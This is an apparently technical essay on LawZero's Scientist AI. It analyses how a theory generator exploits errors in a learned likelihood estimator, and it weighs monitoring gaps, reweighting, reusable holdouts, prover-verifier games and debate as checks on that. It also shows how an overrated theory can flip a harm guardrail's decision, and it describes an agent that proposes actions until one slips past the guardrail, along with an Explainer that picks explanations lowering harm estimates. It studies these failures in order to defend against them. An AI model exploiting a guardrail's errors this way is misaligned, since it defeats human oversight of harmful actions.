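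Control models can also be wrong. In *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations*, Gendreau, Turk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using a fixed neural network to define the true property of every molecule. They trained predictors on a small sample of the network's values and optimized molecules against those predictors. Many of the selected molecules were false positives, even when the predictors had done very well on standard tests.

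*Overconfident Oracles* (Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 methods for designing DNA and proteins under different learned judges. On the fluorescent protein task, a GFlowNet ranked first under one judge and tenth under two others. Retraining one of the judges with five different seeds put three different methods in first place. On a DNA task, sequences made of a single repeated letter scored 0.78 and 0.86 under one judge, although no sequence in the dataset scored above 0.73.

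This makes it harder to interpret the earlier protein experiment, in which a GFlowNet trained on a learned proxy scored only 0.05. That score came from the same type of learned scoring model as one of the two that ranked the GFlowNet tenth. The GFlowNet's designs were probably still poor, since only 5.5% fell within the normal range for fluorescent proteins on five physical measures, such as molecular weight. But the experiment is less direct evidence of exploitation than a laboratory measurement would be.

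More recent papers often check their results with a second model. *Graph Forward Distribution Matching for Molecular Inverse Design* (2026) reports that its method ranked first when two other types of model, trained on identical data, rescored the same molecules. *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) reports that its main conclusion also held in a similar test. These tests can detect errors specific to one type of model, but not errors that come from the shared training data. A method can also keep its rank when every method's scores are inflated.

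*Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement* (2026) compares a learned scorer with the docking program it approximates. On 500 held-out molecules, their scores correlated strongly for all five proteins tested. On molecules generated to score well, the correlation was still positive but varied much more from run to run. A likelihood estimator therefore needs testing on theories the generator proposes as well as on held-out ones.

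Another approach is to restrict the generator to outputs that its scoring model can score reliably. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, gave no reward to molecules too unlike the prediction models' training data. Without this limit, the predicted properties improved, but the molecules became very different from known drugs. Applied to theories, the limit would also exclude some true ones, as would other penalties on unfamiliarity.

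### Tracking the gap during training

Developers of a theory generator could monitor exploitation with a similar comparison. Let L̂ be the likelihood estimate used in training and L̃ an independent estimate on the same data. At training step t, they could compute

gap(t) = average of [log L̂(h) − log L̃(h)] over newly sampled theories − the same average over reference theories

The reference theories should not be selected for a high L̂. They could be samples that the generator produced before it trained on likelihoods. Subtracting their average removes any difference between the estimators that is the same for all theories. Such a difference has no effect on the posterior. Developers could also compare sampled theories with reference theories that have the same L̂, as Langevin and colleagues did with molecules. A remaining gap would suggest that the generator has found unusually large errors.

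The gap will usually understate the problem. Suppose each estimator's errors are Gaussian across a very large number of equally good theories, with standard deviation σ, and the two estimators' errors have a correlation of ρ. Sampling in proportion to L̂ raises the average error of L̂ by σ² and that of L̃ by ρσ², so

gap = (1 − ρ) × σ²

With σ = 3 nats and ρ = 0.5, the estimator overrates the sampled theories by 9 nats more than typical ones, but the gap is only 4.5 nats. If L̃ is exact, the gap is the full 9 nats.

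A gap between the two scores can also appear late in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter language model on scores with a known bias and comparing those scores with clean ones. When the bias favoured certain wording or self-praise, the clean score eventually levelled off or fell while the biased score kept climbing. The timing varied a lot between runs. No exploitation appeared with a bias toward a certain tone on one dataset or toward a certain format on the other.

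In the three-theory example, a generator that starts from the true posterior proposes C about once in 2,900 samples, so a monitor that checks 100 theories at each step will usually show a gap of zero. Once the generator has sampled C and learned its inflated score, the gap rises to about 4 nats. Until then, a small gap is only weak evidence that the estimator has no serious errors.

It helps to track the likelihood separately from the rest of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) gives an example from materials design. The total reward rose by about 17%, mostly because the generated crystals became more diverse, while the metastability measure rose only from 0.272 to 0.321. That gap could have looked like exploitation, but the energy part of the reward had also risen only slightly, and the audit found no exploit. A theory generator's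 total score can similarly rise because its theories are getting shorter, whether or not it is exploiting errors in the likelihood.

### Correcting a sample with exact likelihoods

If developers can calculate exact likelihoods for the theories in a sample, they can correct the sample without retraining anything. They give each theory the weight

w(h) = L(h) / L̂(h) = e^(−ε(h))

where L is the true likelihood. The generator proposes each theory e^ε(h) times too often, apart from a constant, and the weight cancels that factor. For the three theories, with C overrated by 8 nats:

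| Theory | Share of samples | Weight | Share × weight | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41.4% | 1 | 0.414 | 84.4% |
| B | 7.6% | 1 | 0.076 | 15.5% |
| C | 51.0% | e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.03% |

This recovers the true posterior, although about half of the sample is wasted on C. The weight is correct only if the generator is perfectly trained. Otherwise, it should be prior × L divided by the generator's actual probability of producing the theory. That probability is easy to compute when the generator writes theories from left to right, so the correction can also handle incomplete training.

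Reweighting can require far fewer exact likelihoods than correcting the estimator. In the earlier example of one right theory with a million rivals, correcting the largest errors one at a time took about 53,000 exact likelihoods to cut the rivals' share of the probability from 86% to 5%. Reweighting a sample of 1,000 theories takes at most 1,000. About 140 of the samples are the right theory, with a weight of 1, and the rivals' weights are so small that together they typically make up 0.2% or less of the total. But the correction applies only to that sample, and the generator will make the same mistakes in the next one.

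Reweighting fails when the generator never proposes the good theories. In the earlier case where the estimator underrates only A, by 20 nats, a sample of 10,000 theories will almost certainly contain only B and C. B and C have equal weights, so reweighting leaves B with 99.8% of the probability and doesn't reveal that A is missing.

It also fails when a few weights dominate. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

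n × (average weight)² / (average squared weight)

where n is the number of samples. For a very large number of equally good theories with Gaussian errors, the effective sample size is n × e^(−σ²). A sample of 10,000 theories is then worth about 3,700 when σ is 1 nat, 180 when it is 2, and only one when it is 3. The weights should also be computed from all the data at once, so σ here is the error in the total log-likelihood. Even small errors on each observation can therefore make the correction useless for a large dataset.

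Statisticians have an established method called delayed-acceptance Monte Carlo that uses the same ratio to accept or reject theories one at a time. It starts from a current theory h and proposes a change to h′. If the proposals are symmetric, the first stage accepts h′ with probability

min(1, prior(h′) × L̂(h′) / [prior(h) × L̂(h)])

The program calculates the true likelihood of h′ only if h′ passes the first stage. The second stage then accepts h′ with probability min(1, w(h′)/w(h)). Most bad proposals fail at the first stage, which takes little compute, and in the long run the sampler still visits theories in proportion to the true posterior.

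For example, a proposed move from A to C always passes the first stage, because C's inflated score is slightly higher than A's, but it passes the second stage only about once in 3,000 attempts. A move from C to A passes the first stage 81% of the time and always passes the second. Together these rates keep C at 0.03%. A bad estimator now slows the sampler, which may reject nearly everything else for a long time after it reaches a badly underrated theory.

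Both methods need true likelihoods, and developers use a learned estimator because those are hard to compute. Unbiased Monte Carlo estimates can replace the true likelihoods in the weights, and developers can use far more random draws for a final sample than for every step of training. Such estimates are rarely much too high, so if a theory keeps its weight, that weight is probably justified. A theory that loses its weight may just have had unlucky draws, so it is worth checking again.

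### How a check wears out

A held-out dataset gives a reliable test of a theory only if the theory doesn't depend on that data. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives the example of machine learning competitions, where a public leaderboard ranks entries on the same hidden data. Competitors adjust their models after seeing their scores, which gradually fits the models to the hidden data. Their scores can then improve without the models getting better on new data.

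Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, measured how much reusing held-out data can inflate a classifier's score. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A simulated analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and passed a minimum size, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both the training and held-out data.

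Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity. If the training and held-out averages differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, the program returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with added noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

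*The Generic Holdout* reports that when each question can depend on earlier answers, ordinary reuse of held-out data supports a number of questions roughly proportional to the number of held-out examples, while the reusable holdout supports roughly the square of that number. More precisely, Dwork and colleagues show that Thresholdout can answer exponentially many questions as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of the number of held-out examples.

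Thresholdout works on quantities between 0 and 1, but a log-likelihood can be arbitrarily negative, so developers would have to cap and rescale the log-likelihood to use the method on theories. Thresholdout is also quite coarse. Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of 0.04 in their experiment, and the 0.008 nats per observation that put C ahead of A could easily go undetected at that threshold. Their other method, SparseValidate, accepts any yes-or-no question, such as whether a theory fits the held-out data at least as well as a given rival, but limits how many times the answer can signal a failure.

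The risk of a misleading result depends on how much a check reveals, as well as how often developers use it. Dwork and colleagues prove that if all the earlier answers fit into k bits, they multiply the chance of a misleading result by at most 2ᵏ. If developers use a check once, to choose among 20 saved versions of a generator, the choice multiplies that chance by at most 20. If the check instead returns a 10-bit score for each of 1,000 theories, the bound rises to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to guarantee anything. Renz and colleagues suggested stopping training when control scores stop rising. This uses the check more than once, but it is much closer to choosing among 20 versions than to seeing every score.

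An independent estimator similarly becomes less useful as a check if its scores enter the reward. Suppose two estimators have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 3 nats. If the generator trains on only the first, that estimator overrates the sampled theories by 9 nats on average, and developers can detect the full error by comparing its scores with the second estimator's. If the generator trains on the average of the two log-likelihoods, each estimator overrates the sampled theories by 4.5 nats on average. The error is half as large, but developers can no longer detect it by comparing the estimators, because the average gap between them is zero.

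Replacing an exploited estimator may not help for long. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model retrained to resist the exploits a language model had found. Its test accuracy was similar to the original's, but scores on an outside evaluation again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Most of the exploits were new.

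Exact likelihoods stay reliable under repeated use because they contain no errors for a generator to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that a language model's accuracy collapsed late in training while a learned evaluator's reward continued to rise. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Exact likelihoods for a small share of theories might help a theory generator in the same way, but those theories would have to contain the same kinds of errors as the rest.

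### New observations

The strongest check is an observation made after the theories are fixed, because neither the generator nor the estimator can have adapted to it. It tests the estimator only if people can work out what each theory predicts without using the estimator. Otherwise the check belongs in the bottom-left cell of the table, and a persistent bias in the estimator can recur.

A well-chosen experiment can offset the estimator's error in a few trials. Suppose A gives an outcome a probability of 0.9, C gives it 0.1, and anyone can calculate these probabilities directly from the theories. Each time the outcome occurs, A gains 2.2 nats on C. If A is right, it gains an average of about 1.8 nats per trial, so about five trials offset the estimator's 8-nat error.

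LawZero's system would not run such experiments itself. Fornasiere and colleagues write that when two theories fit all past observations equally well, it would average over both and have no drive to find out which is right. LawZero designed it this way for safety, so people have to choose and run the tests. They would also need to be careful about adding the results to the training data. If the system's answers inspired an experiment, training on its results could break LawZero's rule against training on the effects of those answers.

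People could also use the system to choose experiments. Jain and colleagues propose using a GFlowNet's posterior over theories to estimate how informative each experiment would be, but score errors distort these estimates too. When C is overrated by 8 nats, the generator's distribution is split between A and C, so an experiment that separates them looks valuable. When C is overrated by 12 nats, it has 98% of the probability, and under the system's distribution no experiment has an expected information gain of more than 0.1 nats about which theory is right. The experiments most likely to expose a badly overrated theory can therefore seem uninformative, so people should choose some experiments by how strongly the theories' predictions differ, regardless of the probabilities the system gives those theories.

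## When an overrated theory changes an answer

LawZero wants people to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. The estimate is an average over theories, weighted by their probabilities, so an overrated theory can distort it. Suppose the limit is 5%, and theories A, B and C give an action an 8%, 6% and 0.1% chance of causing harm.

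| Score error of C (nats) | Weight of C | Estimated chance of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 7.7% | Block |
| 4 | 1.9% | 7.5% | Block |
| 8 | 51.0% | 3.8% | Allow |
| 12 | 98.3% | 0.2% | Allow |

With correct scores, C gets almost no weight. An 8-nat error raises its weight to about half, which roughly halves the estimate and allows the action. The decision changes once the error reaches about 7.4 nats, which gives C a weight of 35%.

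How much an error matters also depends on the question. If r(h) is the chance of harm under theory h, then

estimated average − correct average = Cov( e^ε(h), r(h) ) / K

where Cov is the covariance under the true posterior and K is again the average of e^ε(h). The answer changes only if the theories' errors are related to what they predict. If C gave the action a 7% chance of harm, the average would be 7.3% even with C at half the weight. So C can be harmless for one question and decisive for another, and testing the system on a few questions may not reveal the error.

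An overrated theory can also make the system too cautious. If A and B gave an action a 1% chance of harm and C gave it 60%, the 8-nat error would raise the estimate from 1% to 31%, and the guardrail would block an action it should allow. Blocking it makes the system less useful but doesn't let a dangerous action through.

A very dangerous action takes only a slightly larger error to let through. If the chance of harm is 80% under both A and B, C would need 94% of the weight to bring the average below 5%. That takes an error of 10.7 nats, 3.3 more than before.

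The guardrail could instead block any action to which some theory with at least 1% of the weight assigns more than a 5% chance of harm. C would then have to be overrated by 12.4 nats to push A's weight below 1%. But a theory that starts with C's weight and wrongly predicts harm would have to be overrated by only 3.4 nats to trigger a block.

### A neutral judge for an untrusted generator

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the generator can sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments without doing damage, provided that a neutral estimator evaluates them. They compare this to pairing a powerful but untrusted prover with a limited but trustworthy verifier. In the theory of proof systems, they note, a verifier can make good use of advice without trusting its source.

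For example, a prover might claim that 8,051 is not a prime number and offer the factors 83 and 97. The verifier only has to multiply them. The prover's methods and goals make no difference, because no amount of searching can find factors of a prime number that pass this check. In some proof systems, the verifier asks random questions and has a small chance of accepting a false claim. But that chance has an upper limit that holds for every false claim and every prover, and the verifier can lower the limit by asking more questions.

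A learned estimator is usually accurate on most inputs but not all. Suppose it seriously overrates one theory in 10,000. A random sample of 100 theories has a 99% chance of containing none of these, but a generator that tries 50,000 unrelated theories has a 99% chance of finding at least one. Scoring a theory again doesn't help, since a fixed network gives it the same score each time.

LawZero's reply would be correct if the estimator were exact. In the 2026 design, the Explainer chooses latent statements and the Predictor supplies their probabilities. With exact probabilities, summing over the possible truth values of those statements gives the same answer whichever statements the Explainer picks, though a bad Explainer could waste computing time.

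When probabilities are approximate, the choice of latent statements can change the answer. Suppose the Explainer could use any of 20 sets of latent statements, and the resulting log-odds of harm scatter around the correct value with a standard deviation of 0.3, similar to the larger average gaps that Potash found in language models. Averaging over randomly chosen sets would shrink the error. But if the Explainer used the set with the lowest estimate, a 7.7% chance of harm would typically be estimated at about 4.5%, which is under the limit. The Explainer could end up favouring such sets even if its training had nothing to do with harm. For example, if it were rewarded for explanations that make answers more certain, it would tend to push the estimated probability of a rare harm toward zero.

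A neutral estimator can also be inaccurate. Bengio and colleagues define neutrality formally in the 2026 safety paper. Roughly, a neutral Predictor's answers stay the same if one swaps possible futures that the prior treats as equivalent. They note that a constant predictor meets this definition. For example, a Predictor that gave every action a 3% chance of harm would favour no outcome, but every action would pass a 5% limit. Checking an untrusted generator requires an estimator that is accurate on the inputs the generator chooses.

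### Experiments with learned verifiers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested how well a learned verifier resists a prover that tries to fool it. In an ideal system, the helpful prover always gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them (completeness), and the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same type (soundness). They considered perfect completeness and soundness impractical for neural networks, so they looked for approximate versions.

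They used language models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school math problems with known answers. In each round, they first trained a verifier on solutions from earlier provers to predict which were correct. They then trained a larger model to play two roles, rewarding it most for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role.

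The verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds, including by kinds of attack they had not been trained on. The sneaky solutions also improved. People checking solutions under time pressure got worse at judging the sneaky ones and better at judging the helpful ones. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids it by leaving the original solver unchanged and training a separate model to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check.

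These results suggest that developers could make a likelihood estimator more robust by training a second generator to look for overrated theories. They would need true likelihoods for the theories it finds, just as Kirchner and colleagues needed the correct answers. The experiment tested soundness only against a limited set of attacks that stayed fairly close to honest solutions. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a certain equilibrium of their game gives perfect completeness and soundness, but the proof allows the prover to be any function, and they have no guarantee that training neural networks will reach it.

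Estimating likelihoods is also harder than their verifier's task, because the estimator must compare two good theories to within a few nats, while the verifier only had to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

### Arguments with many small steps

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue, and a less capable judge decides who is right. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many subclaims that all look plausible, so that nobody can find the false one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

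Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of being true. The whole argument has a 37% chance of being sound. A judge that assigns each step a 99.9% chance will put the whole argument at 90%. The judge's error is 0.009 nats per step, about the same as the 0.008 nats per observation that put C ahead of A.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). They note that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in an earlier experiment, so the problem is not only theoretical. In their protocol, a prover breaks a problem into subclaims, and an estimator only assigns them probabilities. The prover then picks a subclaim to debate further and argues that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.

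"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" shows that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent if the argument is stable, which roughly means that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. Without stability, the protocol may fail to establish a true conclusion, but an honest estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover's false one.

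The prover and estimator closely resemble LawZero's Explainer and Predictor, so this is probably the best theoretical support for trusting the judge instead of the generator, but it leaves a large gap. When two theories fit about equally well, the comparison between them is unstable because a few thousandths of a nat per observation can decide it. The result also shows only what an honest estimator can achieve in the debate, and a particular trained network may not achieve it. Even honesty may not be enough, because *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can argue honestly and still disclose information that they shouldn't.

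### What the accuracy guarantee covers

Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor can check the Explainer's reasoning partly by testing its coherence. If an explanation looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities of its statements must be inconsistent somewhere, and training penalizes this. The same penalty applies to a chain of reasoning that looks sound at every step but reaches a harmful conclusion.

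This should catch explanations whose conclusions don't follow, but it doesn't catch an overrated theory. When C has 51% of the weight, the three weights still add up to one, and 3.8% is the correct average for those weights. The training objective also penalizes coherent mistakes, because only the true posterior brings it to zero, but it averages the penalty over many queries. An average loss of 0.001 nats is compatible with a loss of 1,000 nats on one query in a million.

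Their main accuracy result is that confident mistakes become rare as training continues. To prove this, they assume that the Predictor's answers approach those of the true posterior on all but a vanishing share of the queries the system will face in use. They define a confident mistake relative to a chosen level. At a level of 10%, for example, it is an estimate below 5% when the true posterior probability is above 10%, or an estimate above 95% when the true probability is below 90%. They acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries.

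Rare mistakes become common if something selects for them. Suppose the Predictor makes a serious mistake on one proposed explanation in a million. If the Explainer generates 1,000 explanations and uses the one that scores best on some criterion, the chance of using one with such a mistake is at most one in 1,000. But training that moves the Explainer's distribution by just 14 nats of KL divergence could make it propose explanations with these mistakes every time. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, language models moved more than 200 nats from their starting point.

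Whether the convergence assumption covers an optimized Explainer depends on which queries it includes. If it includes the Explainer's statements, it assumes that the Predictor is accurate on whatever the Explainer has learned to propose, which is the point in dispute. The proof also keeps the distribution of queries fixed, but the mix of statements would change as the Explainer trained. If the assumption includes only users' questions, it applies to the final answers. Those answers depend on the Explainer's choices, so it assumes that the choices do no lasting harm.

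Bengio and colleagues recommend a safety margin to allow for errors. With a limit of 5% and a margin of 4 percentage points, the guardrail would block anything with an estimated chance of harm above 1%. It would block the action when C is overrated by 8 nats, but not by 12, because the estimate is then 0.2%. Developers who chose the margin by measuring errors on ordinary queries might make it too small even for the 8-nat case.

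An error can also reinforce itself. In the 2025 design, the inference machine may learn from data simulated by the same theories it scores. If it overrates C by 8 nats, C supplies about half of the simulations and A's share falls from 84% to 41%. The network then trains less on A's simulations. A network that reasons poorly with a true theory tends to underrate it, so A would lose more weight and supply even fewer simulations. As a rough model, suppose each nat of error causes g more nats in the next round. An initial error of ε then grows to ε / (1 − g) if g is below one, and without limit otherwise. With g = 0.4, an error of 5 nats grows to 8.3, and C's weight rises from 5% to 59%. The true value of g is unknown, but giving every theory a minimum share of the simulations might keep it low. The 2026 design could have a similar problem, because the Predictor learns partly from latent statements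 whose truth values come from its own probabilities.

### Why LawZero expects coordinated errors to be rare

The safety theorem in the 2026 paper addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor whose errors combine to cause a serious harm, such as an AI system escaping human oversight. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would take many false reassurances that fit together. In one example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users over 100 critical turns of conversation each. The guardrail would have to wrongly judge all 10,000 turns safe to allow this. If 1% of possible Predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, only a fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

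In the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio makes the same point with the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good and a player has to find a good one about 100 times, choosing at random will succeed with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Reliable success at something this difficult suggests that some process has been optimizing for it.

The theorem turns this into a bound that holds at every step of training:

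P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialized Predictors are grouped by training loss. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous Predictors in any group. Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be extremely small, because so many errors have to fit together. They expect C_bad to be modest, because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Dangerous Predictors could become more common only if they shared some feature that training favours for other reasons.

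If both quantities are as small as expected, this is a strong argument that a Predictor that persistently misleads people is unlikely to emerge by accident. The proof is a few lines of algebra, but neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the argument by searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, although finding none wouldn't prove it.

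The theorem does not cover uncoordinated mistakes, such as a single wrong decision caused by an overrated theory. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement released with the paper, lists deliberate misuse and larger agentic systems built on the Predictor as further exclusions. The paper also excludes adversarial queries, which are designed to make the Predictor fail.

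A single overrated theory could also cause many errors. If C implies that a whole class of chemicals is harmless, overrating C lowers the estimated harm of every action that involves them. One mistake could then lead the guardrail to give 10,000 false reassurances, and there would be no reason to multiply 1% by itself 10,000 times. Bengio and colleagues use that calculation only as an illustration. In their more detailed analysis, they count how many independent errors a harm requires and warn that dangerous Predictors may be much less rare if the necessary errors barely affect the training loss. Even so, an arbitrary overrated theory is unlikely to give false reassurance at every point where a particular harmful plan needs it.

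An AI agent could get around this by adapting its plan to the guardrail's errors. If it keeps proposing actions until one passes, it will tend to find actions that C wrongly treats as safe. Answering a question after his talk, Bengio said that developers will need to design agents that don't exploit weaknesses in the guardrail, and that he has plans for this. According to the 2026 paper, treating untrusted text as a record of what someone wrote instead of as an instruction should give partial protection. That should help against instructions hidden in a document, but not when the Predictor underestimates an action's harm.

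In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt about whether training can produce an honest estimator. Ward also co-wrote LawZero's safety paper. They describe an AI weather reporter whose developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall but have no measurements of sunshine. One possible system honestly reports its own best estimate of whether the sun shone. Another predicts what the evaluators would conclude. If the evaluators are always right during training, both systems get the same feedback. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, and they say their results apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI.

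The theorem rules out certainty, and LawZero claims only that a dangerous outcome is very unlikely. Bengio and colleagues argue that a latent statement with the wrong meaning would explain many kinds of data poorly, so training would tend to correct it. But when asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said these meanings might drift, a possibility he could not completely rule out. A likelihood estimator has a similar weakness on broad theories, where developers have no true likelihoods to check it against.

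### Exploitation without a goal

A theory generator can exploit score errors without having a goal. Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. They say a classifier trained with log-likelihood has no goal by this definition. The same seems true of a generator that samples theories in proportion to a score, but it still gives overrated theories too much probability. Selection alone is enough to cause this, just as picking the highest-scoring held-out molecules was enough to yield inflated scores in Langevin and colleagues' reanalysis.

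LawZero's main protection against hidden goals is to keep the real-world effects of the Predictor's answers out of training. This doesn't prevent a theory generator from exploiting score errors, because those errors come from estimating how well theories fit a fixed dataset, which any system that learns from data must do.

A generator that exploits estimator errors without pursuing a goal should still be easier to deal with than a deceptive one. A system that wanted people to approve an action would lower its harm estimates for that action, and might behave differently when it detected a test. An overrated theory doesn't systematically favour approval, and its score error is the same whether or not anyone is checking. Developers can look for the error by recomputing likelihoods with an independent method, without having to allow for a generator that is trying to hide it.
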